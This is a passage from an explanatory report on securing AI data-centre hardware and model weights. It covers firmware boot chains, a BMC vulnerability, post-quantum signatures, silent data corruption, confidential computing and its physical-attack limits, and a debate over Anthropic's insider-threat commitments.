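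1. In the factory, the chip's maker burns a hash (a short fingerprint) of its public keys into fuses, which nobody can restore once they have blown. The maker keeps the matching private keys and signs its firmware with them.
2. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture.
3. This boot program loads the first piece of firmware and the public keys packaged with it. It hashes the keys and compares the result with the fuses.
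4. If the two match, it uses the keys to check the firmware's signature. Changing a single bit of the firmware would make this check fail.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with the lowest number that the fuses allow, and rejects anything older.
6. It records a measurement, which is a hash of the firmware it is about to run, and hands over control.
7. That firmware checks and measures the next stage, and so on up to the operating system.

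The signature checks, called secure boot, stop a machine from running code that the maker never signed. The record of hashes, called measured boot, doesn't block any code, but it lets the operator, or a distant customer using remote attestation, see exactly which version ran. An operator needs both because a signature shows only where firmware came from, and the maker may have signed a version with a serious flaw.

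Old firmware is dangerous because it still carries a valid signature. Without a version check, an attacker could reinstall it and exploit a flaw that the maker has since fixed. CHIPS Alliance sets aside 128 bits of Caliptra's fuses for the version number and one more bit that turns the check off, so buyers have reason to ask how the maker set that bit.

Blocking old firmware prevents operators from undoing a faulty update. Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026), which promotes the firmware security company Eclypsium, gives an example from NVIDIA's servers. Once a machine that uses NVIDIA's Secure AI features has moved to firmware 1.8.0, it can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. An earlier release, 1.6.0, had a bug that could make a GPU lose its internal connection to the server during startup. If a release that blocks rollback has a similar bug, the operator has to wait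 for NVIDIA to fix it. A careful operator will try such an update on a few machines first, which leaves the rest exposed for longer to the flaws it fixes.

The fuses also let a maker cancel a stolen signing key, but a company that kept losing its keys would eventually run out of replacements. Caliptra has four revocation bits for keys of the common elliptic-curve type and 32 for one of the newer types.

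### Who signs and who installs

No single company controls the whole sequence. Companies usually divide the work as follows, although the largest clouds design their own servers and write more of the firmware themselves.

| Piece | Who writes and signs it | Who can replace it | How the hand-over fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot program in ROM | Chip designer | Nobody | A flaw lasts as long as the chip |
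| Accelerator firmware | Chip designer | Cloud provider | The provider puts off an update that needs downtime |
| BMC and startup firmware | A specialist firm writes it; the server maker adapts and signs it | Cloud provider, once the server maker releases an update | A finished fix waits at the server maker |
| Operating system and hypervisor | Cloud provider or its software supplier | Cloud provider | The provider secures this layer without checking the ones below |

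Secure boot can fail when a server maker doesn't replace its supplier's test key with its own. In 2024 the security firm Binarly reported, in *PKfail*, that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key from AMI, a large firmware supplier, even though the key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had leaked, so anyone who found it could bypass secure boot on those models. AMI's decision to supply a clearly marked sample and the manufacturers' decision to turn on secure boot were each reasonable, but they gave no protection without a new key.

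The cloud provider, as the owner of its machines, has some control over what runs on them. In slides for Hot Chips (2023), a chip design conference, Caliptra's designers proposed that only the vendor should write a chip's root-of-trust firmware, but that the owner could authorise it too. The owner could then refuse firmware that the vendor had properly signed, which is a useful check because the vendor's signature would otherwise be enough. CHIPS Alliance announced that version 2.1 also supports ownership transfer, so the right to authorise code can pass to a machine's new owner.

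A model developer that rents the machine signs none of these pieces. It depends on hand-overs between three or four companies and has no contract with most of them. Guo and Tomlinson list threats to the BMC and startup firmware but leave the supply chain, where the hand-overs take place, to separate work.

### Caliptra, S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. OCP wants every device to have a root of trust that verifies firmware at startup, ensures that updates are authentic and restores the firmware if it becomes corrupt. Before Caliptra, each chip company met these goals in its own way. The Hot Chips slides describe many solutions with many deficiencies, and a cloud provider with a dozen kinds of device had to assess each one separately.

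Anyone may use or contribute to Caliptra's chip design and firmware. The project's four founders make up the technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Outsiders can also test the design. The security consultancy NCC Group (2023) reviewed it for Microsoft, looking for, among other things, ways to drop a measurement without leaving a trace.

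Publishing Caliptra's design doesn't prove that the chip in a particular rack matches it, and a chip designer can still connect a good root of trust badly to the rest of the chip. Because the code is shared, a bug in Caliptra's boot program could affect AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA chips at once, and nobody could patch the chips already sold. Caliptra is probably still the better choice, because a small, stable program that rivals have all examined should have fewer bugs than several private ones, provided people keep examining it.

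OCP's other approach is to set requirements for whatever design a vendor chooses. In October 2023 it launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), in which approved outside firms review a device's hardware and firmware and publish reports. Lightwave's *Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program addresses data center security issues* (2023) reported that OCP wanted to cut the cost of repeated audits. In OCP's announcement, Gunter Ollmann of IOActive, which carries out such audits, said vendors had been piecing together overlapping and inconsistent demands from their many data-centre customers.

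S.A.F.E. had no pass mark. A report could confirm that a competent reviewer had looked at a device without stating what the device ought to have had. In January 2026 OCP added S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of requirements for each type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes the review service of a testing company, Keysight, describes several:

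- Production firmware must carry post-quantum signatures, which should withstand attack by a quantum computer.
- Devices must block rollback to old firmware.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware and make the result available for attestation.
- Servers need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra.
- Roots of trust must resist deliberately induced faults and leaks through side channels.

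Semiconductor Engineering suggests that a company making a new accelerator hire a reviewer while the architecture is still a draft, when correcting a mistake takes only time in meetings.

OCP's "must" requirements allow exceptions. OCP calls them practical and understandable "rather than definite specifications", and if a device misses one, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway and why. This flexibility is sensible for such varied hardware, but it makes the result depend heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Buyers also have to enforce the requirements. Microsoft or Google can refuse to buy a device that fails, but a small neocloud can do little more than read the report. It still benefits if the large clouds insist on the requirements, since chip designers rarely make a less secure version for everyone else.

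### A flaw in the management controller

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC SPx, the baseboard management controller (BMC) software that AMI sells to server makers. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* classifies it as an authentication bypass by spoofing, meaning the controller accepts false evidence of identity and lets an attacker in without a valid login. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists its severity as 10.0, the maximum.

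An intruder who controls the BMC has the same powers over the server as its administrators, and the score reflects this. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* adds that security software in the operating system can't detect an intruder working at a lower level.

Eclypsium found the flaw while looking into an earlier one that AMI had already patched. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* confirms that the old patch worked but describes a new flaw with a similar effect. The researchers couldn't tell whether the first fix was incomplete or a change elsewhere had caused the new one. They confirmed the new flaw on servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, including the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA GPUs and is sold for training AI models. The UAE advisory also lists Lenovo.

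These competing brands all bought the same code, so a customer that spreads its orders among them to avoid depending on one supplier may still depend on AMI. This dependence isn't visible from the outside of the server, so the customer needs a list of each machine's software components to find it.

AMI released the fix on 11 March 2025, and MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025) marks versions before 12.7 and 13.5 in the two affected series as vulnerable. AMI couldn't install the fix on servers itself, so each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, test it and publish an update. Each operator then had to take machines out of service to apply it. The Hacker News (2025) reported soon after AMI's release that HPE and Lenovo had published updates, and that nobody had seen an attack. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* later described server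 makers as slow to pass the fix on.

On 25 June 2025, fifteen weeks after the patch, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Cyber Security News says it is reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA gave federal agencies until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product. The entry is good evidence that attackers used the flaw, but it doesn't identify them or their victims, so it doesn't show whether they reached any AI company's servers.

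Secure boot would not have prevented any of this, because the vulnerable firmware was genuine. Measured boot would have helped an operator list the machines that still ran it. Checks on the other devices could also limit the damage. If an intruder who controls the BMC tries to install altered firmware on an accelerator that has its own root of trust, the accelerator should reject it, along with any older version that has been blocked. This is a good reason to give each device a separate root of trust instead of relying on one controller to verify the whole server.

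Some server makers use OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to AMI's software, but it also relies on shared components. NVIDIA's firmware guide for its DGX B200 AI server lists two flaws in U-Boot, the widely used program that starts the server's OpenBMC controller. NVIDIA has released patched firmware for both. With open code, though, a server maker can also write its own fix without waiting for a supplier.

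### Changing the signature algorithm

A weakness in the mathematics behind firmware signatures is much harder to fix than a flaw in BMC software, which an operator can correct with an update. Most of these signatures use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could forge the maker's signature and get malicious firmware through every check in the startup sequence.

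Changing the signature algorithm is harder for a chip than for a website, which only needs new software and a new certificate. The boot program that checks a chip's first signature is in ROM, and the hash of the trusted keys is in fuses. If the designers gave the program no way to check a newer kind of signature, no later update can add one. Signing later stages with a better algorithm doesn't help much, because an attacker who can break the old algorithm can forge the first stage and have it skip the remaining checks.

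On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It wants them to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order has also brought the deadline for the wider federal government forward from 2035 to 2030.

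The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director partly explained the hurry that same day, 2 December. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies don't consider the flaws an immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

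The statement doesn't name an algorithm or mention firmware, so it doesn't show that an attacker can forge a firmware signature, or that a server with RSA or elliptic-curve keys in its fuses is unsafe today. It also doesn't rule out either in the future. The companies recommend the new standards because these rely on different mathematics. This suggests that the problem is somewhere in the older public-key methods, which firmware signatures also use.

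Signatures are at less risk than secrets in one respect, because a forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts it, whereas a spy can record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. But accelerators stay in service for years, so a company that buys one today with only an old-style key in its fuses is relying on the algorithm to stay secure for the life of the chip. The statement makes that riskier than it seemed in November.

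Anthropic and OpenAI promised to move their own systems to the new post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. They can replace their own software and certificates, but they can't change the fuses in a rented accelerator, so they depend on the chip designers for firmware. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the other companies supporting the government's guidance, but not NVIDIA, AMD or Intel. AMD and NVIDIA help run Caliptra, which already supports post-quantum signatures, so the omission shouldn't be taken as reluctance. But a developer that wants to know when its accelerators will have these signatures should ask its suppliers in writing.

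Designers also have to choose which new algorithm to build in, and a separate discovery has complicated that choice. In November 2026 Anthropic shared results on the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's new signature standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best known attacks. The group's cryptographers expect others to improve the attack. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that some systems already use ML-DSA to sign software and advises against changing them for now.

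That advice suits software, which can be changed later, but a chip designer has to choose before manufacture. Caliptra 2.1 stores a hash that covers an elliptic-curve key together with either an ML-DSA key or a key for LMS, an older scheme that doesn't use lattices. If the chip requires both signatures, an attacker has to break two schemes based on unrelated mathematics, which is why the review group recommends hybrids. LMS is the more conservative choice, but each LMS key can sign only a limited number of times, and a maker that accidentally reuses part of one can let an attacker forge signatures. A firmware team can manage this more easily than a busy website could because it signs few releases.

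### Chips that return wrong results

Signature checks cannot detect silent data corruption, in which a defective processor produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The program then uses that result in its next step.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which files disappeared from a database because of a fault in one processor core. The core computed the integer part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The program was calculating a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and didn't write it out. The same core gave correct answers for many other numbers.

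*Cores that Don't Count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) describes a processor core at Google that encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the error when it decrypted the data. A test that encrypted and decrypted on that core alone would have found no fault, but decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. A company that encrypted its model weights on such a core could lose them without an attack.

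Operators' measured rates vary, partly because they count different things:

- Google found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines.
- Alibaba tested more than a million processors and found 3.61 faulty ones per 10,000, as Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*.
- Meta put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025).
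- During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The Llama figure is the least reliable guide to how common the problem is, because it includes only the corruption that somebody noticed.

Rates this low still matter in a large training job. Suppose that one chip in 1,000 is faulty and that faults occur independently. A job using 10,000 chips would contain ten faulty ones on average, and the chance of it containing none would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Screening that caught 90% of faulty chips beforehand would raise that chance to only 37%. Screening would have to catch 99% of them to raise it to 90%.

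Factory tests miss many of these defects because they appear only with certain data, at certain temperatures or after the chip has aged. Operators therefore keep testing after installation. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit et al., 2022) compares two methods used at Meta. Fleetscanner runs long tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, and Ripple runs very short ones alongside live work. Ripple found about 70% of the defects within 15 days. Fleetscanner took around six months to cover the fleet but caught some defects that Ripple missed. Long tests use machine time and short ones slow down live work, so an operator has to decide how many wrong answers it can tolerate.

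Model developers can also check the calculation itself. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Google repeated suspicious steps exactly and compared the results to find the faulty machine. It also scanned idle machines and kept spares ready. Repeating a step works only if the software gives identical results each time on sound hardware, and developers often give this up for speed.

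It is less clear how much harm an undetected fault does. Chips that train a model together combine their results after each step, so one chip's error can reach every copy of the model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma et al., 2025) compared training on machines that had failed screening with training on healthy ones. Most of the faulty machines' errors were small, but some runs ended with noticeably different weights, and a few had sudden jumps in training loss. Gradual drift in the weights is harder for a developer to spot than a sudden jump in loss, because nobody knows what the weights would have been on sound hardware.

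The information needed to diagnose a fault is spread across companies. The developer sees the abnormal training result, the cloud provider knows which machine produced it, and the chip designer has the circuit diagrams and the best tests. A routine scan may also find a fault weeks later, after the developer has finished with the machine. The provider can replace the machine, but the developer needs to know the dates its job ran there to decide whether to repeat part of the training from an earlier saved copy.

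## Protecting weights and prompts from the machine's operator

A developer can rent a server with genuine firmware and sound chips and still lose its model to the server's owner. No accelerator can run a large model on encrypted data at a useful speed, so the weights stay readable in the server's memory while it runs the model.

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, so an administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy the weights without defeating any security measure. Cloud providers restrict this power. AWS's Nitro System, for example, moves management functions onto dedicated hardware and gives AWS staff no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. NCC Group, the consultancy that also reviewed Caliptra, examined the design in 2023 and found no gaps in it. Nitro is a good defence against a dishonest AWS employee,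 but AWS designs the hardware and writes the software and could change either, so the customer still has to trust AWS as a company.

In principle, confidential computing means the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider either, because the developer releases the decryption key only after the machine passes a series of checks.

### How the key reaches the machine

On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the process runs roughly as follows.

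1. **Protected virtual machine.** The main processor, made by AMD or Intel, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never reveals to the hypervisor. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP and Intel calls its version TDX. The developer has to trust the processor's maker, and also all the software inside the virtual machine, where an ordinary bug is as useful to an attacker as it would be anywhere else.
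2. **Authenticated link.** The virtual machine asks the GPU for its certificate, which traces back to a secret that NVIDIA put in the chip's fuses at the factory. The two then agree on a session key. Without this check, a dishonest operator could present a program that imitates a GPU and collect whatever the virtual machine sent it. The developer trusts NVIDIA to have certified only real GPUs.
3. **Encrypted transfers.** On Hopper, the GPU generation that includes the H100, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. The virtual machine encrypts data with the session key and leaves it in ordinary memory, and the GPU copies it in and decrypts it. The GPU also blocks the rest of the server from reading its own high-bandwidth memory. Hopper doesn't encrypt that memory, so the developer relies on the difficulty of tapping wires inside a sealed chip package.
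4. **Attestation report.** The main processor and the GPU each sign a report of the firmware they are running and of settings such as whether debugging is off. The developer supplies a fresh random number for the report, so that the operator can't submit an old one.
5. **Verification.** A program called a verifier checks the signatures, makes sure that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. The developer trusts whoever runs the verifier and whoever wrote the list.
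6. **Key release.** If everything matches, the developer's key server sends the decryption key in a form that only that virtual machine can open. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

Confidential computing protects against one party, the one with administrator access to the machine. That operator can still switch the machine off and see when data moves and how much. Confidential computing also doesn't stop a thief who steals a developer's credentials and uses them to request keys from the key server.

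A developer needs to check the report before copying readable weights to the machine, because if the check comes afterwards and the report is bad, the operator may already have taken the weights.

### When the chip designer also checks the chip

A developer can send a GPU's report to NVIDIA's verification service and get back a signed verdict. This is convenient because NVIDIA keeps the list of acceptable measurements up to date. But NVIDIA also designs the chip, writes its firmware, certifies its identity and publishes that list, so one serious mistake or dishonest act at the company could defeat all of the GPU checks at once.

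A developer can instead run its own verifier, using tools that NVIDIA publishes. The developer then doesn't have to worry about an outage or break-in at NVIDIA's service, and it can restrict firmware to versions it has chosen. If a government ordered NVIDIA to sign altered firmware for one customer's machines, a verifier with a fixed list of hashes would reject it because its hash would be different, but a verifier that accepted whatever NVIDIA currently approved might let it through. A fixed list wouldn't protect against a back door in the silicon. The developer can also use a hash only to identify the firmware version, not to judge whether it is safe, and outsiders can't read most of NVIDIA's code.

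A developer can also use another company's attestation service to check the machines. Intel and Microsoft both offer one, but a developer that uses Microsoft's service to check machines in Azure is relying on the operator to check its own machines. The same problem arises with the key server. If the developer keeps its keys in a key management service that the cloud provider controls, the company it is trying to exclude still holds them. The developer can avoid this by running a key server on its own premises, but if that server fails, no new machine can load the model.

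Confidential computing makes a developer less dependent on the operator, so it is only partly right to say that it just moves the developer's trust to NVIDIA. A developer that uses NVIDIA's chips has to trust NVIDIA anyway, because a malicious GPU could leak the weights in any mode. NVIDIA would also find it harder to steal from machines in someone else's building, since the stolen data would have to leave over the operator's network. Even so, a developer should be able to reject a chip on its own judgement, and it can't do that with only a verdict from NVIDIA's service.

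### What the protection costs

NVIDIA's engineers reported in 2023 that an H100 computes as fast in confidential mode as in ordinary mode, because the weights in its own memory are already decrypted. Sending data to the H100 is slower, because the main processor has to encrypt everything it sends. This limited transfers to roughly 4 gigabytes a second, on a link that can otherwise carry about 64, so a 70-gigabyte model would take about 18 seconds to load instead of just over one. After that, little needs to cross the link, since a prompt of a thousand tokens takes up a few kilobytes.

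Measurements of whole systems fit this explanation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that confidential mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and had almost no effect on larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on an H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more work at once.

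Protection on Hopper, however, slows training more than anyone would accept for a frontier model. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results after every step, and protected Hopper GPUs must encrypt each exchange at one end and decrypt it at the other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) found that with four GPUs, each training step took eight times as long on average and more than 41 times as long in the worst case.

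Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts the fast links between GPUs in hardware. It can also exchange data directly with protected memory if the main processor supports the same standard. NVIDIA says throughput is nearly the same as without encryption. This is plausible, since the hardware removes the two main causes of delay. But independent measurements mostly cover Hopper, so a developer should test its own workload before relying on the claim. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its next platform, Vera Rubin, would extend the protection across a whole rack.

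A 7% overhead on the $30 billion of Azure capacity that Anthropic agreed to buy would use up about $2 billion of computing. Newer chips should have a lower overhead, but a security team that wants confidential mode on everywhere will need to show the finance department a measured figure.

### How NVIDIA, Google and Apple differ

NVIDIA sells confidential computing as a feature of its chips, for use in anyone's data centre. Google and Apple have built protected services for their own AI features, on machines they control.

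| | NVIDIA confidential computing | Google Private AI Compute | Apple Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Hide weights and prompts from the operator | Hide users' data from Google's staff | Hide users' data from Apple's staff |
| Hardware | NVIDIA GPUs with AMD or Intel processors | Google's TPUs with AMD processors | Apple's own chips |
| What outsiders can check | A signed report from each GPU | Attestation, and a published outside review | Attestation, and a public log of the server software |
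| Whom the user still trusts | NVIDIA, and AMD or Intel | Google, and AMD | Apple |

Apple's system, introduced in 2024, gives outsiders the most to examine. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run and records them in a log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. A user's iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can decrypt it. To run a version that kept people's requests, Apple would first have to publish it, and a researcher might find it. Apple also removed the remote login tools that administrators normally use, and it inspects server components before they go into service.

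Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models on sensitive personal data. NCC Group reviewed it and found some flaws, including a timing leak that might let someone link a request to a user. It concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. That exception is reasonable for people who already trust Google with their photographs, but protection with such an exception would be no use to Anthropic, which rents TPUs from Google and competes with it.

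NVIDIA's approach is designed to protect a company's weights from the owner of the machine they run on. Neither Apple nor Google set out to do this for other companies' weights, but Google uses NVIDIA's approach to protect its own. In 2025 Google announced that customers could run Gemini in their own data centres on Blackwell systems with confidential computing, which keeps the weights from the customers.

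### What model developers asked for

OpenAI called for this kind of protection in May 2024, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It wanted accelerators that could prove their identity, and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the chip. Ideally, only particular GPUs would be able to decrypt a given copy. OpenAI also proposed better isolation between networks and tenants, stronger physical security, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and research into the remaining gaps.

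Much of the first proposal now exists. Microsoft made virtual machines with confidential H100s generally available later in 2024, and other cloud providers followed. Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode for WhatsApp's AI features. Blackwell has since added the encrypted links that large models need. Developers seldom say whether they use these features for their own most valuable models, so it is unclear how widespread that use is.

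In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published the *Confidential Inference Paper*, which sets out the three parties involved in running a model and a design for protecting both weights and prompts. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) The model's owner encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. The user's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches protected software, which passes it to the model and encrypts the answer.

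Anthropic's accompanying account describes a small program, called a loader, that runs inside a trusted virtual machine. The loader handles the decrypted data and runs only code that Anthropic's secure build system has signed. The much larger programs that receive requests, count tokens and direct traffic never have access to readable prompts. This separation is the most useful idea in the design, because reviewers can check a small loader far more thoroughly than an entire serving system.

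The design also supports accelerators without a confidential mode. The trusted virtual machine then controls access to the accelerator, but the accelerator's memory and the link between the two have weaker protection. This compromise matters especially to Anthropic, which uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. Protection that worked only on NVIDIA's hardware would leave copies of the same weights exposed on the other chips.

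Confidential inference also makes it harder to look for misuse, because the operator can't read prompts. On Bedrock, for example, AWS's reviewers couldn't examine flagged prompts. The classifiers would have to run inside the protected area, and someone would have to hold a key to any prompts kept for 30 days. A developer could release that key only to approved monitoring software, but the developer would still have to decide whether a human may ever look at what the software finds.

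### Attacks from inside the building

Steps 1 and 4 depend on the main processor's memory encryption withstanding someone with physical access to the server. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks showing that it may not. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
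|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | About $50 | Data protected by Intel's SGX; a way past AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines; secret keys from AMD-protected virtual machines |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current AI servers use.

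The attacks exploit a compromise in how the processors encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can learn from the repetition. The processors also don't reliably detect when someone replaces a newer encrypted value with an old one. Early versions of SGX did detect this, but the extra record-keeping limited them to a small area of memory. Intel dropped that protection when it extended encryption to all of a large server's memory, and AMD's memory encryption never had it.

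None of the three teams read weights out of an NVIDIA GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which sits inside the chip package, out of an interposer's reach. But TEE.fail showed that an attacker doesn't need to read that memory. With a stolen Intel attestation key, an attacker can forge the main processor's report and also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that work runs without protection while appearing to be protected. A model developer's key server could then send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. Strong encryption on the GPU wouldn't help, because the attacker can decrypt the weights before they get there.

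AMD and Intel responded that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the lists of attackers a product is supposed to stop. NVIDIA pointed to physical controls as a way to reduce the risk. The vendors have a serious engineering reason for their position, since detecting every substitution across terabytes of memory would reduce speed and capacity. Most customers also worry more about remote hackers and other tenants than about a technician with a circuit board. The attacker needs time alone with an opened server, and data centres have locks, cameras and guards.

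But the vendors' answer relies on the operator's guards to keep the operator's own staff away from the memory sockets, and model developers buy confidential computing largely to avoid depending on the operator. Confidential computing is still worth using because it should stop a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, but it can't yet support the claim that the operator is unable to read the weights.

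A developer can limit the damage by releasing keys only to specific machines that it knows are in a particular building. Someone who extracts a key from a second-hand server at home would then get nothing. The operator's own technician is harder to stop, because the machines they work on are already approved to receive keys. To guard against the technician, the developer needs tamper detection, or cameras and access records that someone other than the operator controls.

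### The dispute over cloud insiders

In November 2025, a few weeks after the attacks became public, Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was then the strictest level in force for a released model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes the requirement that the company be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and lists corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

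Habryka's argument has four premises:

1. The promise covers espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because nothing in the policy exempts them.
2. Weights that require ASL-3 protection sit in those companies' ordinary data centres. He inferred this from the many cloud regions that offer Claude.
3. A team with a senior executive's backing could get physical access to the machines, and could alter the access logs or divert a new copy of the model.
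4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights.

If all four are true, Anthropic had promised protection that it couldn't provide. Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He estimated a 6% or so chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, and he didn't regard Anthropic's choice of hosts as especially reckless. He objected because Anthropic's written commitment seemed weaker than its wording implied. Critics replied that the theft would be a felony and would ruin the company that tried it. That is a good reason to expect such thefts to be rare, but it doesn't answer his argument, because Anthropic hadn't limited its promise to likely attacks.

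Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He then told Habryka that a policy change of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said more directly that the threat was out of scope.

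Anthropic (2026) describes the May change as a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic had previously excluded from scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process ...". If a Google data-centre manager counts as an insider, the footnote excludes that manager and premise 1 is false.

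Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that including everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines would enlarge the exempt group from 50–100 people to two or three thousand. Karnofsky pointed out that security agencies define an insider as anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners were authorised to use the weights.

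The wording supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees", not to its suppliers. Its explanation of the change, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also refers to the small number of employees who might be able to steal a model. Anthropic argued that such thefts would hardly affect the danger it was worried about, which was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. That is a sensible reason to spend less effort on a rival cloud company, which wants the weights for commercial advantage, but it applies equally to any other corporate espionage team, and Anthropic had put those in scope.

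The two men moved closer to agreement as the exchange went on. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of insiders as people authorised to use the weights, and he couldn't explain why the footnote referred to systems instead. On his reading, a cloud employee who can reach the machine but has no permission to use the weights is in scope after all. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he wasn't confident of it and hadn't reviewed all the details.

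That left premise 4, an engineering question. In Anthropic's favour, its 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections lists the controls it requires of partners, including access approval, audit logs, multi-person code review and protections against insider threats. A defender of cloud security also cited Nitro's lack of operator access and NCC Group's review of Nitro. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He added that Anthropic would hardly have published a paper on the requirements for confidential inference if its data centres already met them.

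His inference from the paper is suggestive but weak, since a company may publish a design it has only partly built. The interposer attacks are better evidence for premise 4. They defeated memory encryption designed to keep the operator out, using equipment that any of these companies could easily afford. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design, which is different from attacking a server with unlimited time and tools. The partner controls also depend on the partner wanting them to work. Access approvals and audit logs should catch a lone employee, but an executive who ordered the theft would be in charge of the people who approve access and keep the logs.

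Habryka was probably right about what Anthropic had promised, and a determined cloud company could plausibly have taken the weights. Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on security arrangements that neither it nor its partners have made public.

### What Anthropic's policy says now

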